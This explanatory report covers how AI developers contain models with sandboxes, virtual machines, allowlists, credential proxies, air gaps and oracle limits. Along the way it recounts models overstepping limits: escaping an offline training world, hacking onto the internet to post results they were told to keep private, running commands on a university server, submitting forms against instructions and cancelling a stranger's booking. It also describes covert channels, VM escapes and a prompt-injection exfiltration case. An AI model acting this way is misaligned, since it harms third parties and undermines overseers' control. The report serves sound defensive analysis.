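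OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running any job in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Later it restored a more limited way to run code and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume, as Help Net Security reports. One question in the Scottish Human Rights Commission's *The proportionality principle explained* is whether a restriction is a blanket policy or allows for different cases. A blanket stop was reasonable while nobody knew which other jobs had the same weakness, but it became harder to defend as OpenAI learned more. By mid-August the company was reserving its strictest controls for Astra and other hacking-related work, which fits the proportionality test well.

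### Reinforcement learning training of a frontier model

Training is harder to confine because the list of access it needs is long and keeps changing. A security engineer at OpenAI, who posts anonymously on X, wrote in September that training jobs depend on many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported the post. Nobody can remove "all other access" without an up-to-date list of what each environment requires.

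Models that will browse the web for users have to practice browsing. OpenAI built an "offline world" for this from stored and indexed web pages, where models can search, browse and use applications without touching a live site. The models may communicate only with agents they are authorized to contact. This is a good use of the least-restrictive-means rule, because the models lose access to other people's servers but can still learn most of what they need. They will probably miss some things, because stored pages go out of date and may not respond as live ones do.

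A model can reach the offline world and might attack it, so OpenAI's September guidelines recommend red-teaming every service that a model could touch during training, including the internet cache, according to The Indian Express. The need for this precaution is clear from an incident on September 20, when a model in training used a misconfiguration to get around the offline world and gained limited access to the internet.

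A milder arrangement would give models live access and rely on monitors to catch misuse. That is hard to justify after the incidents of 2026, because a monitor may raise the alarm only after a model has broken into someone's server. The next stricter arrangement is a full air gap.

### How OpenAI shifts its safeguards between stages

Developers also have to decide how much to rely on containment compared with other safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI described how it balances the two. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

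Sandboxing and monitoring are the main safeguards during research. In both kinds of deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important, because a sandbox cannot prevent harm done through access that the work requires. Monitoring continues, and in internal deployment it focuses on attempts to get around security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorized destinations, according to IT之家.

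Proportionality supports this shift, but only if the evidence of alignment improves as the access grows. A safety review does not change what a model is capable of. One such transition has already gone wrong at OpenAI. Transformer reports that OpenAI told its model for long tasks to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

Monitoring also works better on some models than on others. A model that writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. OpenAI measures this difference during training and before deployment. If a new model's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, the monitor prevents less harm, and a stricter sandbox may be justified even if the two models are equally capable.

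### The dispute over air gaps

By September, the anonymous engineer was getting five to ten comments on almost every post about sandbox security, many of them telling OpenAI to unplug its models. On October 23, the company announced that it had removed live internet access from all frontier training. It enforces this separation with virtual machines and controls on its network and cloud systems, which is less strict than what the commenters seemed to want. An air gap would also remove the physical connection, including the one that lets staff work remotely.

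Before OpenAI's announcement, Adler told *Fortune* that separating AI data centers from the internet would in effect mean stationing research teams inside them, "in Iowa or elsewhere", according to InfoCom's Greek-language report. He also questioned whether the added security would justify the overhead for a company that did this alone.

An air gap would have kept the model offline on September 20 no matter how badly someone had configured the network, and would have spared OpenAI at least part of the 11-day pause that followed. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the software boundary. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A difficult or conspicuous route could still exist, and the agents did find ways out of virtual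 machines.

An air gap would still leave some risks. The same agents found a way to signal each other through a processor's cache, which works just as well in a building with no outside connection. A model could still tamper with the code researchers use to run experiments. Staff would also have to carry data in and finished models out, so the boundary would still need guarding.

The burden of an air gap depends largely on what OpenAI isolates. Governments run air-gapped networks for secret work, so it can be done, but moving thousands of researchers to data centers would be enormously disruptive. Adler's doubts are persuasive for ordinary training, at least while the software boundary holds against the strongest models available to attack it. They are much weaker for a short test of a model's hacking ability, which a small team could run on site with a few separate machines. His point about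 acting alone also depends on what rivals do. Anthropic began to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. That falls well short of an air gap, but it suggests that OpenAI would not always have to bear such burdens alone.

Vaughan would air-gap potential targets whose capture could endanger many lives at once, such as power grids, water supplies, air traffic control and weapons command systems. He would take these off the public internet and leave everything else connected. Where data has to leave such a system, he would use a data diode, a device that physically allows traffic in only one direction. This approach applies the strictest measure where the possible harm is greatest, and it protects against every developer's models, including those of developers who take no precautions. It would not have protected Hugging Face, which has to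 be online to do business.

### The costs of confining too tightly or too loosely

Excessive confinement loses work that a system could have done and can also make it less safe. Examples include the Codex users who switched to Full Access and the evidence that developers give up. If OpenAI had kept its model for long tasks in a narrow test environment, it would have had fewer incidents but known less about how the model fails. Strict rules can also delay safety research, because researchers need access to the same models. When OpenAI moved jobs into its more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, while a significant number of other Astra jobs stayed paused.

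If confinement is too loose, others may suffer the consequences, as Hugging Face did. Damage inside a company could be harder to notice. Transformer points out that models increasingly write the code used to develop and monitor their successors, and that a capable one could quietly alter figures or hide inconvenient results. A sandbox that blocks the internet wouldn't prevent this, because the model would be misusing access that its job requires. The least-privilege remedy is to deny the model write access to the experiments used to judge it or its successor.

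Users and researchers complain every day about a sandbox that is too strict, whereas one that is too loose may cause no trouble for months and then let a model into another company's servers. A developer that adjusts its limits mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them too loose. To correct for this, it can record how much each restriction hinders work and pay people to look for access that no task needs.

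## Building the isolation: sandboxes, virtual machines and physical separation

Once engineers decide that an agent needs no network access, they have to enforce that decision. The options range from a few extra rules in the operating system to a computer in a locked room, and they differ mainly in how much the confined program still shares with the machine around it. A program can attack whatever it shares, so sharing less usually makes the system more secure, but also slower, more expensive or less convenient.

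### What the isolation has to guarantee

Babcock and colleagues want developers to be able to treat a running AI system as a fixed calculation, in which the same inputs always give the same outputs and nothing else gets in or out. Each of their requirements rules out one way a real computer departs from that ideal.

Blocking unexpected channels takes more than cutting the internet connection. A system might read deleted files left in a disk's free space, store information for a later test, or signal through radio interference. Logs are reliable only if the system has no control over them. Otherwise, a programmer who inspects its state may not see the calculation that actually took place. A tripwire, an automatic check that halts a misbehaving system, works only if the system cannot remove it. Babcock and colleagues would also stop the system from examining its tripwires closely, presumably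 so that it cannot learn to avoid them. Secure reset means restoring the hardware to a clean state after each test. The reset cannot be trusted if the system could have rewritten firmware, the low-level software inside devices, because wiping the disk leaves firmware intact.

The paper suggests, as future work, a tool that inspects a virtual machine and detects any code missing from an approved list. This would come close to guaranteeing that only intended code runs, which is not among the paper's requirements. The tool would suit an AI system that is a fixed program, but a coding agent writes and runs new programs all day, and nobody can approve them all in advance. For agents, the guarantee has to cover the software around the model instead, so that new code can run inside the boundary but cannot change the monitor, the logs or the boundary itself.

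All of this has to hold even if the system turns out to be much more capable than the testers expected.

### The ladder from process sandbox to air gap

| Method | What it separates | What it still shares with its surroundings | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The files, network connections and system functions a program may use | The kernel and much of the user's environment | Little speed, but strict rules can block useful tools |
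| Container | The program's view of files, processes and network, and its share of processor time and memory | The kernel | A short start-up, and someone has to prepare the environment |
| Container with gVisor | Most requests to the kernel, which a substitute kernel handles | The host's kernel, through a narrower interface | Slower system calls and file access |
| Virtual machine | The whole operating system | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the physical processor | Boot time, memory and awkward access to graphics processors |
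| Separate hardware | Processor, memory and disks | The network and the systems that manage the machines | Machines that sometimes stand idle |
| Air gap | All connections to outside networks | The building, the staff and whatever they carry in or out | Staff on site and slow transfers of data |

A program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open a file or send data. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a flaw in how it handles one system call can give the program that control. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the software methods of isolation from the viewpoint of an OpenAI engineer who builds sandboxes for agents.

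A process sandbox runs the program on the ordinary operating system but limits what it can request from that system. On Linux, for example, a filter called seccomp rejects system calls that its rules do not permit. Writing the rules is the hard part, because nobody can predict every tool an open-ended agent will need. If a rule is too strict, a legitimate tool fails and the user has to wait for the operator to change the rule.

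A container adds a private view of the machine. The agent may see only three processes, numbered 1 to 3, while the host lists the same three among hundreds. Linux can also cap the processor time and memory that a container uses, so one runaway agent cannot use up what the others need. But containers share the host's kernel, so one successful kernel exploit can expose every other sandbox on the machine.

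gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts a substitute kernel in between. The substitute runs as an ordinary program, without the real kernel's powers, and handles most system calls itself. An attacker would have to break the substitute first and then find another flaw in the real kernel, using only the few requests that the substitute may make. The extra step takes time. In 2019, researchers at the University of Wisconsin found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long under gVisor, and that opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so the figure for files is probably much too high today. A program that mostly calculates makes few system calls and loses little either way.

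A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. Modern processors have a mode for this, so an agent that takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine still does not control the host. The agent can still attack the hypervisor and the software that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, supports many devices, and attackers have found flaws in that code. Engineers have responded with microVMs, which support few devices and are often written in a programming language that prevents common memory errors. Engineers can also confine each virtual device separately, so that a flaw in the disk software gives no access to the network.

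Firecracker, the microVM system behind some of Amazon's cloud services, can start running a customer's code in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than five megabytes of memory per machine, by Amazon's own figures. But switching between the virtual machine and the host still takes time, and the host has to request back any memory a virtual machine no longer needs. Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to manage. Giving a whole GPU to one sandbox keeps the others from using it, although some hardware can split a GPU between several. Babcock and colleagues also worried in 2016 that GPUs have complex firmware and share memory with the host without the protections that ordinary processors have. Many agents don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model runs on GPUs elsewhere and the sandbox only carries out its commands.

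Bhardwaj advises companies to start with microVMs and look for something lighter only if these don't work. In his experience, teams often try containers and gVisor before discovering that their agents need a full Linux machine. He argues that engineers can often fix poor performance later, while a security breach may permanently destroy trust. This is one engineer's judgment, with no comparative data behind it, but the falling overhead of virtual machines supports it. Babcock and colleagues classed a mechanism as "light" if it burdened developers about as much as adopting a software library, and thought developers in 2016 would accept nothing heavier. A virtual machine that starts in an eighth of a second comes close to that standard for cloud agents.

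Virtual machines also make it easy to reset the disk. The agent writes to a copy of a standard disk image, and the copy takes up new space only where the agent changes something. Deleting the copy restores the original state. On long tasks, a hardware fault could destroy days of work, so Bhardwaj recommends saving the disk at intervals and restoring it on another machine if necessary. A saved disk also preserves anything harmful the agent has left there, so a cautious operator would reuse it only within the same task and begin the next task from the standard image.

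Two virtual machines on one computer still share a processor, which could allow a covert channel like the one OpenAI's red-teaming agents found. Giving each sandbox its own computer removes that channel, but the operator can no longer use idle capacity on one computer for work on another.

An air gap also removes the outside network, but achieving one takes more than unplugging a cable. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers may create unintended connections to get around a technical problem. A system could also send radio signals by adjusting its calculations to change its hardware's emissions. Shielding against this exists, mainly in military use. For most developers, the more pressing danger is probably an engineer connecting the system through a phone to meet a deadline.

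### Anthropic's three designs

A stronger isolation method doesn't help if it stops the product from working. OpenAI considered using Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine built into Windows, for its programming agent Codex. It rejected this option because Codex needs direct access to a developer's own tools and working environment, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic faced the same problem with three products and chose a different method for each.

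In the chat application claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. The code never reaches the user's computer, so users need no technical knowledge to stay safe. The main risk is to Anthropic and other customers on the same servers. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot access the user's own files.

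Claude Code has to work on the user's machine because the project is there. Its users are mostly developers, who can read a command and judge whether to allow it, so Anthropic first let the agent read files freely and had it ask for approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these requests, so Anthropic added a process sandbox built on existing macOS and Linux tools. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure harm, but fewer requests should make it easier to pay attention to those that remain.

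The design deliberately lets a program outside the sandbox decide whether each command runs inside it. This is a weakness because a tired user or a cleverly worded malicious instruction can cause a command to run without the sandbox.

Claude Cowork is for office work, and its users often cannot tell a harmless command from one that deletes their files. Asking them to approve commands would give them a responsibility they cannot meet. Anthropic therefore put Cowork in a virtual machine on the user's computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Users can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them.

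At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it had the authority to grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not even explain what was wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop, which passes requests between the model and its tools, to the host and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the code can reach. That is probably a reasonable trade-off for a product that works, but the loop now processes the model's output directly on the user's computer, so a flaw in it would matter more.

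The virtual machine had another drawback that Anthropic had not expected. The security software that companies run on their employees' computers could not monitor activity inside Cowork. Administrators can now collect records of what the agent did, but only afterwards. Isolation had made it harder to meet Babcock and colleagues' requirement for reliable checks.

### Why custom parts failed first

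The standard parts, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors, proved dependable in all three products, but the code Anthropic had written around them failed. In Cowork, a custom filter for network traffic let data out through a destination that Anthropic had approved. In Claude Code, researchers reported three flaws in which the program acted on files from a new project before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed these by making the program wait for the user's answer.

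It attributes this to the years attackers have spent on the standard tools, which have grown stronger with each attack that failed or led to a repair. New code hasn't been tested this way. It probably also matters that a custom filter has a harder task. A hypervisor enforces a general rule, that nothing inside may touch the host, whereas a custom filter has to decide whether a particular request is acceptable, which depends on what the product is for.

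The evidence comes from one company's account of a few incidents, and established software has flaws too. OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped from hardened virtual machines. Developers also cannot avoid custom code entirely, because no standard tool can determine which account an agent should be using. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, Anthropic spent its review effort on the newer parts it had built itself. That seems right, and it also helps to keep such parts small.

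### OpenAI's layers since July 2026

Engineers can use several of these methods together. OpenAI chose microVMs over containers and gVisor, as The Stack, a technology news site, reports. But a virtual machine alone would not have closed the route through a connected server that the models used in July. Since the July breach, OpenAI has described three layers for its research systems:

- Sandboxes limit what the model's programs may do.
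- Virtual machines separate the work from the computer underneath.
- Network and cloud perimeters cut the entire cluster of computers off from the internet, and models use an offline copy of the web instead.

In August, OpenAI set the rule that breaking into one workload, or one service that supports it, must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also began to require strong isolation for software that only processes a model's output, such as a program that grades an answer or displays an image. If the program has a flaw, the model's output could exploit it, and the program may have access that the model lacks.

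The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back permissions that stayed active even when unused. It kept some connections for measuring performance, recording activity and checking identities. Red-teaming agents found flaws in almost all of the services behind these connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. Several of those services exist to make the system safer. A logging service, for example, helps people monitor the system, but it is also a possible escape route because it must carry data from the sandbox to people outside.

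### The arithmetic of several layers

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting through each of three layers, and the layers fail independently. Its chance of getting through all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%, which is one case in 8,000. A single layer that good would be very hard to build, and this is the main attraction of defense in depth.

Now add a 1% chance that one shared flaw defeats all three layers together. If *s* is the probability of the shared flaw, *f* the chance that each layer fails otherwise, and *n* the number of layers, the chance that everything fails is

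*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*ⁿ.

In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01%. The shared flaw makes total failure about 80 times as likely. A fourth layer would barely help, since the result could never fall below 1%. Reducing the chance of the shared flaw to 0.1% would lower the total to about 0.11%.

Layers can share a flaw if one password opens several of them or if they use the same software. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI, while testing its boundary, found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool. Brotli is part of Node.js, which runs programs, and of Envoy, which manages network traffic. A developer with Node.js in its sandbox and Envoy at the edge of its network could have had the same flaw in two layers without knowing it.

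The number of safeguards can therefore overstate how well a system is contained. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine, but the kernel inside that machine enforces four of them. An agent that took control of this kernel could defeat all four at once, leaving only the other two certain to hold. Anthropic planned for this and designed the system to rely mainly on those two.

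Layers can also fail together without any shared flaw, because they all face the same model. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being weak and getting through each layer 1% of the time, and a 10% chance of being strong and getting through each 41% of the time. Averaged over both possibilities, each layer still fails 5% of the time. But the chance that all three fail is now about 0.69%, or 55 times the figure for independent layers, and almost all of it comes from the strong model. A developer that tests each layer separately and multiplies the results would underestimate the chance that all three fail.

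Detection helps in both cases. Babcock and colleagues describe nested layers, where a system can attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones, and they want alarms that detect each break. If an alarm stops the model 80% of the time after it breaks the first layer, and again after it breaks the second, only 4% of otherwise successful escapes go through, and the 1.01% falls to about 0.04%. This estimate assumes that the model crosses the layers one at a time, slowly enough for someone to respond, and that the alarms don't have the same flaw as the layers. Babcock and colleagues prefer to put the alarms in the outer layers, where the system would find them harder to detect or disable.

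Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, has taken layering furthest in his multilevel model of AI boxing, which borrows from the safety engineering of nuclear plants. The model has four levels: the developer designs the AI to fail safely; limits its abilities and adds circuit breakers; isolates it from the world; and prepares measures to stop it if it escapes. Turchin collects about 50 ideas across these levels and relies on many of them being independent. Such different measures are less likely to share a technical flaw than two filters that use the same software. A flaw in a hypervisor, for example, would not give a model an ability it never had. But a sufficiently capable model might defeat several kinds of measures, so 50 safeguards provide far fewer than 50 independent chances of stopping it.

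### Guillotine: a computer designed for confinement

Another way to deal with shared flaws is to share less hardware. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for AI models that might threaten humanity, together with the processors and memory it would run on. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor shares processor cores with the programs it confines. It can leave traces of its activity in those cores, which a model could study to learn how to escape. Guillotine gives the hypervisor its own cores and memory, with no physical connection through which the model could read them.

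The hypervisor can pause the model's cores, inspect and change their contents, run them one step at a time or turn them off. It can also stop the model from adding new executable code to its own program, which comes close to guaranteeing that only intended code runs. To use a GPU, a disk or the network, the model writes a request to a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it seems reasonable, operates the device itself.

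Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model communicates under the usual monitoring.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of what it does.
3. Severed: the model cannot communicate, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it.
4. Offline: the machine loses power, and switches physically disconnect its cables.
5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
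6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level of isolation by itself, but only people can relax the restrictions. Five of the seven administrators must agree to relax them, and three must agree to tighten them. A model would therefore have to manipulate five administrators to get itself released or to keep the others from shutting it down. The control console and the hypervisor also exchange regular signals, and if these stop, the machine goes offline. An ordinary fault could also stop the signals, so an operator would have to accept some needless shutdowns.

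Guillotine is a design on paper, with no prototype or measurements. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that it would make models more expensive to run, and suggest lawmakers could require it for the most dangerous models and reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. The added expense could be large, because GPUs do most of a model's calculations and every request to them would pass through the hypervisor. Physical measures such as flooding a data center would not affect a copy of the model that had already left it.

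The design also covers only models that have finished training, while OpenAI's breaches in July and September happened during testing and training. Extending it to training would be difficult because training continually changes the model and spreads the work over many processors. But some of its ideas don't need new chips. A developer could adopt the voting rule now and connect its sandbox controls through a separate network that no model can reach.

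## Controlling what crosses the boundary: networks, credentials, answers and people

Even a strongly sandboxed system must exchange data with the outside world to be useful. A coding agent needs software packages, a research assistant needs web pages, and even a model under test has to return its answers. Because these channels are deliberately open, a model can misuse them without breaking out of the sandbox. In two of the incidents Anthropic learned most from, data left through a channel the company had permitted.

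### Networks: deny by default, then allow by list

Operators usually block all network traffic except to the few destinations a task needs, which they put on an allowlist. They give the sandbox a single exit through a proxy, a program that forwards traffic on behalf of others. When the agent requests a web page, the proxy forwards the request if the destination is on the allowlist. Otherwise it refuses and records the attempt.

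Name lookups, which turn a web address into a numerical one, have to pass through the same control, because a lookup is also a message to another machine. According to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat, the misconfiguration that let one of its models out on September 20 was in this part of the network.

An allowlist keeps an unlisted address closed until someone asks for it, whereas a blocklist, which allows everything except known dangers, fails whenever its author overlooks one. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, recommends raising an alert when the boundary blocks traffic, since repeated refusals may mean that an agent is testing its limits.

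### What an allowlist entry grants

An allowlist that checks only destinations doesn't limit what an agent does with the services on it. Anthropic learned this from a flaw that an outside party reported in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The allowlist included Anthropic's servers because Cowork cannot run without them. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

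Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function that anyone can reach at that address, whereas it previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe places. In this case, those functions included uploading files to any customer's account. To narrow the permission, the company added a second proxy that passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the token issued to that session. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program.

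A list of allowed addresses can grant much more access than it appears to. Suppose an operator allows ten addresses, each offering 50 functions, and the task needs three functions at each. The list grants 500 functions, 470 of which the task doesn't need. Rules that name functions as well as addresses would block those 470, but someone would have to write the rules and fix them whenever a service changed.

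If a model can hack, giving it access to a tool it needs for a task may let it do more than the tool's owner intended. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a scientific analysis tool on a university's website, then ran its own commands on the university's server. Most people would have put that tool on an allowlist without hesitation. How much access an allowlist entry gives therefore depends partly on the model, and a list that was safe for one model may be unsafe for its successor.

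OpenAI's sandboxes had an opening of this kind before July 2026. For some tasks, OpenAI switched off internet access but still let models install packages from Artifactory, a third-party product that stores software packages. The store had its own route to the internet, and by Lampson's rule of transitivity it was part of the boundary. Installing the likely packages in advance would avoid the problem, but some tasks would fail because a model needed a package nobody foresaw.

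Approvals also go out of date. Anthropic points out that a user can inspect a tool installed on their own machine and keep it at the same version, while the owner of a remote tool can change it at any time after the user has approved it. Anthropic advises people to try unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first.

Incoming traffic carries a different risk, called prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions aimed at the model. On one benchmark, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for single attempts, but 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Anthropic scans what tools return before the model reads it, despite the delay, because a successful attack would appear in later logs only as an authorized request. If the scan misses an attack, the harm it can do depends on the limits on outgoing traffic.

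### Replacing the web with a copy

OpenAI now trains its frontier models in an "offline world", which is stricter than any allowlist of live sites because no request reaches other people's servers. Engadget reports that the models still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer.

A model can practice much of the skill of using the web on a saved copy, including choosing search terms, following links, finding a figure in a long document and deciding between sources that disagree. The copy even has an advantage over the live web for training and testing, because its pages stay the same until someone updates them. Developers can therefore repeat a run under the same conditions, which was one of Babcock and colleagues' requirements for a container.

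Besides going out of date, the copy lacks any page that nobody thought to store and most of the responses that live sites would give. A stored page cannot confirm a train booking or answer a message unless someone simulates the service, and a simulation includes only the responses its designers thought of. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that it is still unknown how well this training compares with training on the live web.

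The lack of real responses is also the main safety benefit of using a copy of the web. In one of Anthropic's runs on live websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. In another, a model submitted a police tip form with invented information, which ended up marked as spam. On a copy of the web, neither form would have reached anyone. Because nobody would complain there, the developer has to look for such mistakes and penalize them. Otherwise, a model might learn from thousands of harmless attempts that submitting a form has no consequences.

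Anthropic has restricted live access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and gave up others, which is a drawback because outsiders use public evaluations to compare models. The company also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behavior. In tests, the updated tools blocked every reported case, according to The Tribune. But the engineers already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block a new one.

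### Keys the agent never holds

Many services check a credential, such as a password or a digital key, to decide what a visitor may do. CoSAI recommends a proxy that lets an agent use a credential without holding it. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds the key outside the sandbox and forwards the request to the service. The agent receives the result but never the key, so an attacker cannot trick it into giving the key away. The agent can still misuse the key through the proxy while the task lasts, so the credential needs its own limits.

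Cowork similarly gives the virtual machine a token instead of the user's passwords. The token is valid for one session and has fewer powers than the user's own login. Anyone responding to an incident can revoke the token without affecting the login.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. According to CoSAI, a fixed database password and a reusable network key made the damage at Hugging Face worse. It recommends issuing credentials for a single task and revoking them when the task ends. But an agent can do a lot even with a token that expires after an hour. The attack on Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour, or 17,600 over four and a half days. CoSAI would therefore add circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when its pattern of access looks unusual.

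In an incident in Australia that came to light in August 2026, a consumer's assistant, powered by Claude, was booking a gym class when it cancelled a stranger's reservation without anyone asking it to. The gym's booking system did not check whose reservation a customer was cancelling. The assistant used only the access it had legitimately received, so an allowlist, a virtual machine and an hourly token would all have allowed the cancellation.

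CoSAI concludes that an operator has to control what an agent may do with a service as well as which services it can reach. A permission should specify who is acting, what they may do, to whose property and under what conditions. For example, "may use the gym's booking system" would become "may book and cancel this customer's own classes". The gym can best enforce this limit because it knows which reservation belongs to whom. If it doesn't, the assistant's maker could keep a list of the reservations made for the user and block requests to cancel any other. That would work for one gym, but a general-purpose assistant might visit thousands of sites, each with its own rules.

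Permissions should also be limited when one agent hands work to another. An agent that may read a firm's invoices and pay those under $500 should give a helper that summarizes invoices permission only to read them. CoSAI wants each helper's authority to be no wider in any respect than that of the agent that delegated to it. If a service cannot enforce the narrower permission, the request should fail. Applied strictly, this would rule out many existing services, which recognize a customer's login but not a helper with only some of the customer's permissions.

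### Oracles and the size of an answer

An operator could remove an AI system's network access, tools and credentials, and let it only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, analyzed such a system, called an oracle, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, presents the main ideas more briefly. Both papers concern AI far more intelligent than people, but the limits they discuss apply to weaker systems too.

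The companion paper's case for oracles is that they are easier to make safe than AI that acts by itself. Libertarians and communists would want an independent AI to pursue different values, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. A developer would therefore have far less to specify. This advantage shrinks if people act on the answers unthinkingly. If users run an oracle's code without reading it, for example, the oracle affects the world almost as directly as an agent does.

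An operator can also restrict the answers a system may give. Yampolskiy's 2012 proposal set out levels of communication, from free exchange down to a choice among a few fixed answers. The table lists limits of this kind alongside two others from the oracle literature, on memory and input.

| Limit | What it prevents or makes harder | What usefulness it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with no tools | Direct action on other systems | People have to carry out every suggestion themselves |
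| Short answers in a fixed format | Long persuasive arguments and most hidden messages | Explanations, essays and computer programs |
| Only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | Almost all persuasion by argument | Any idea the questioner has not already thought of |
| A reset after every run | Plans that develop over several conversations | Memory, and with it long projects |
| Restricted input | Some knowledge of its keepers and its surroundings | Facts it needs for a good answer |
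| No communication | Any influence through its answers | All of the answers |

We can measure the limits on answers in bits. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries about 1.6. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, so a page carries about 3,000. To smuggle out a program of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, an oracle with three possible answers would need more than 5,000 questions and an accomplice who could decode the answers.

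Limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers slows hidden messages, but it slows honest answers just as much. A probability given to three digits carries about ten bits. Getting the same figure from yes-or-no answers takes about ten questions and leaks about as much. The benefit is that the questioner controls the subject, so the oracle cannot bring up its own release.

The number of bits in an answer does not measure how much the answer matters. If a health ministry asks an AI whether a new vaccine is safe enough for a whole country, a false "yes" could do enormous harm. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges that an oracle limited to narrow answers can still steer people through those answers.

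One remedy is to check a random sample of answers. People would ask only questions that they could eventually answer themselves, and would choose which answers to check after the oracle has given them, so that it cannot behave well just for the test. If 1,000 checked answers are all correct, a rule of thumb is that no more than about 0.3% of all its answers are likely to be false. That is useful to know if each error does only a little harm. But if the oracle gives a million answers and lies only in the most important one, the sample has a one-in-1,000 chance of catching the lie. The operator should also check the most important answers, but checking them all would remove much of the reason to have an oracle.

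Another remedy is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would work only if they all told the same one. But preventing communication is difficult. Covert channels can arise wherever two programs share a resource, and OpenAI's red-teaming agents signaled each other through a shared processor. An operator can remove the shared resource, limit how much information the channel can carry, or monitor the channel for use. OpenAI added checks for models trying to collaborate to its monitoring, according to Engadget.

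Papers on oracle AI express less confidence in restricting input, because a very intelligent system could infer much from the questions alone, and nobody could tell how much the questions had revealed. On this view, OpenAI's offline world is designed with the right priorities, since models there can read widely but have no permitted way to write to anyone outside.

Resets look more useful now than the people who proposed them probably expected. Lampson already required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. Agent developers instead let agents keep information, and Anthropic reports that more and more of it persists between sessions. If an attacker gets a malicious instruction into that memory, the agent loads it again every time it starts. A full reset would remove the instruction but also the agent's knowledge of the project, so developers need a way to inspect memory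 and delete only part of it.

### The AI-box role-plays

Under most of these limits, a person still reads the answers and may have the power to let the system out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats manipulating people as an oracle's most dangerous tool. Its main evidence is a series of role-plays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI.

Two people play the AI-box game over text chat. One plays an AI confined to a box, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to release the AI before time runs out; otherwise the gatekeeper wins. Yudkowsky played the AI five times against people who had approached him. They had to listen for at least two hours and would receive $10 if they kept him in. Three of the five let him out.

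Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Both men won often but not always, according to Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*.

Yudkowsky won three of his five games. Even if his opponents had been chosen at random, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they had asked to play, so they may have been unusually confident or interested in AI risk. Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether he used an argument that a real AI could use or one that works only in a game, such as the claim that a win for the AI would alert people to the danger.

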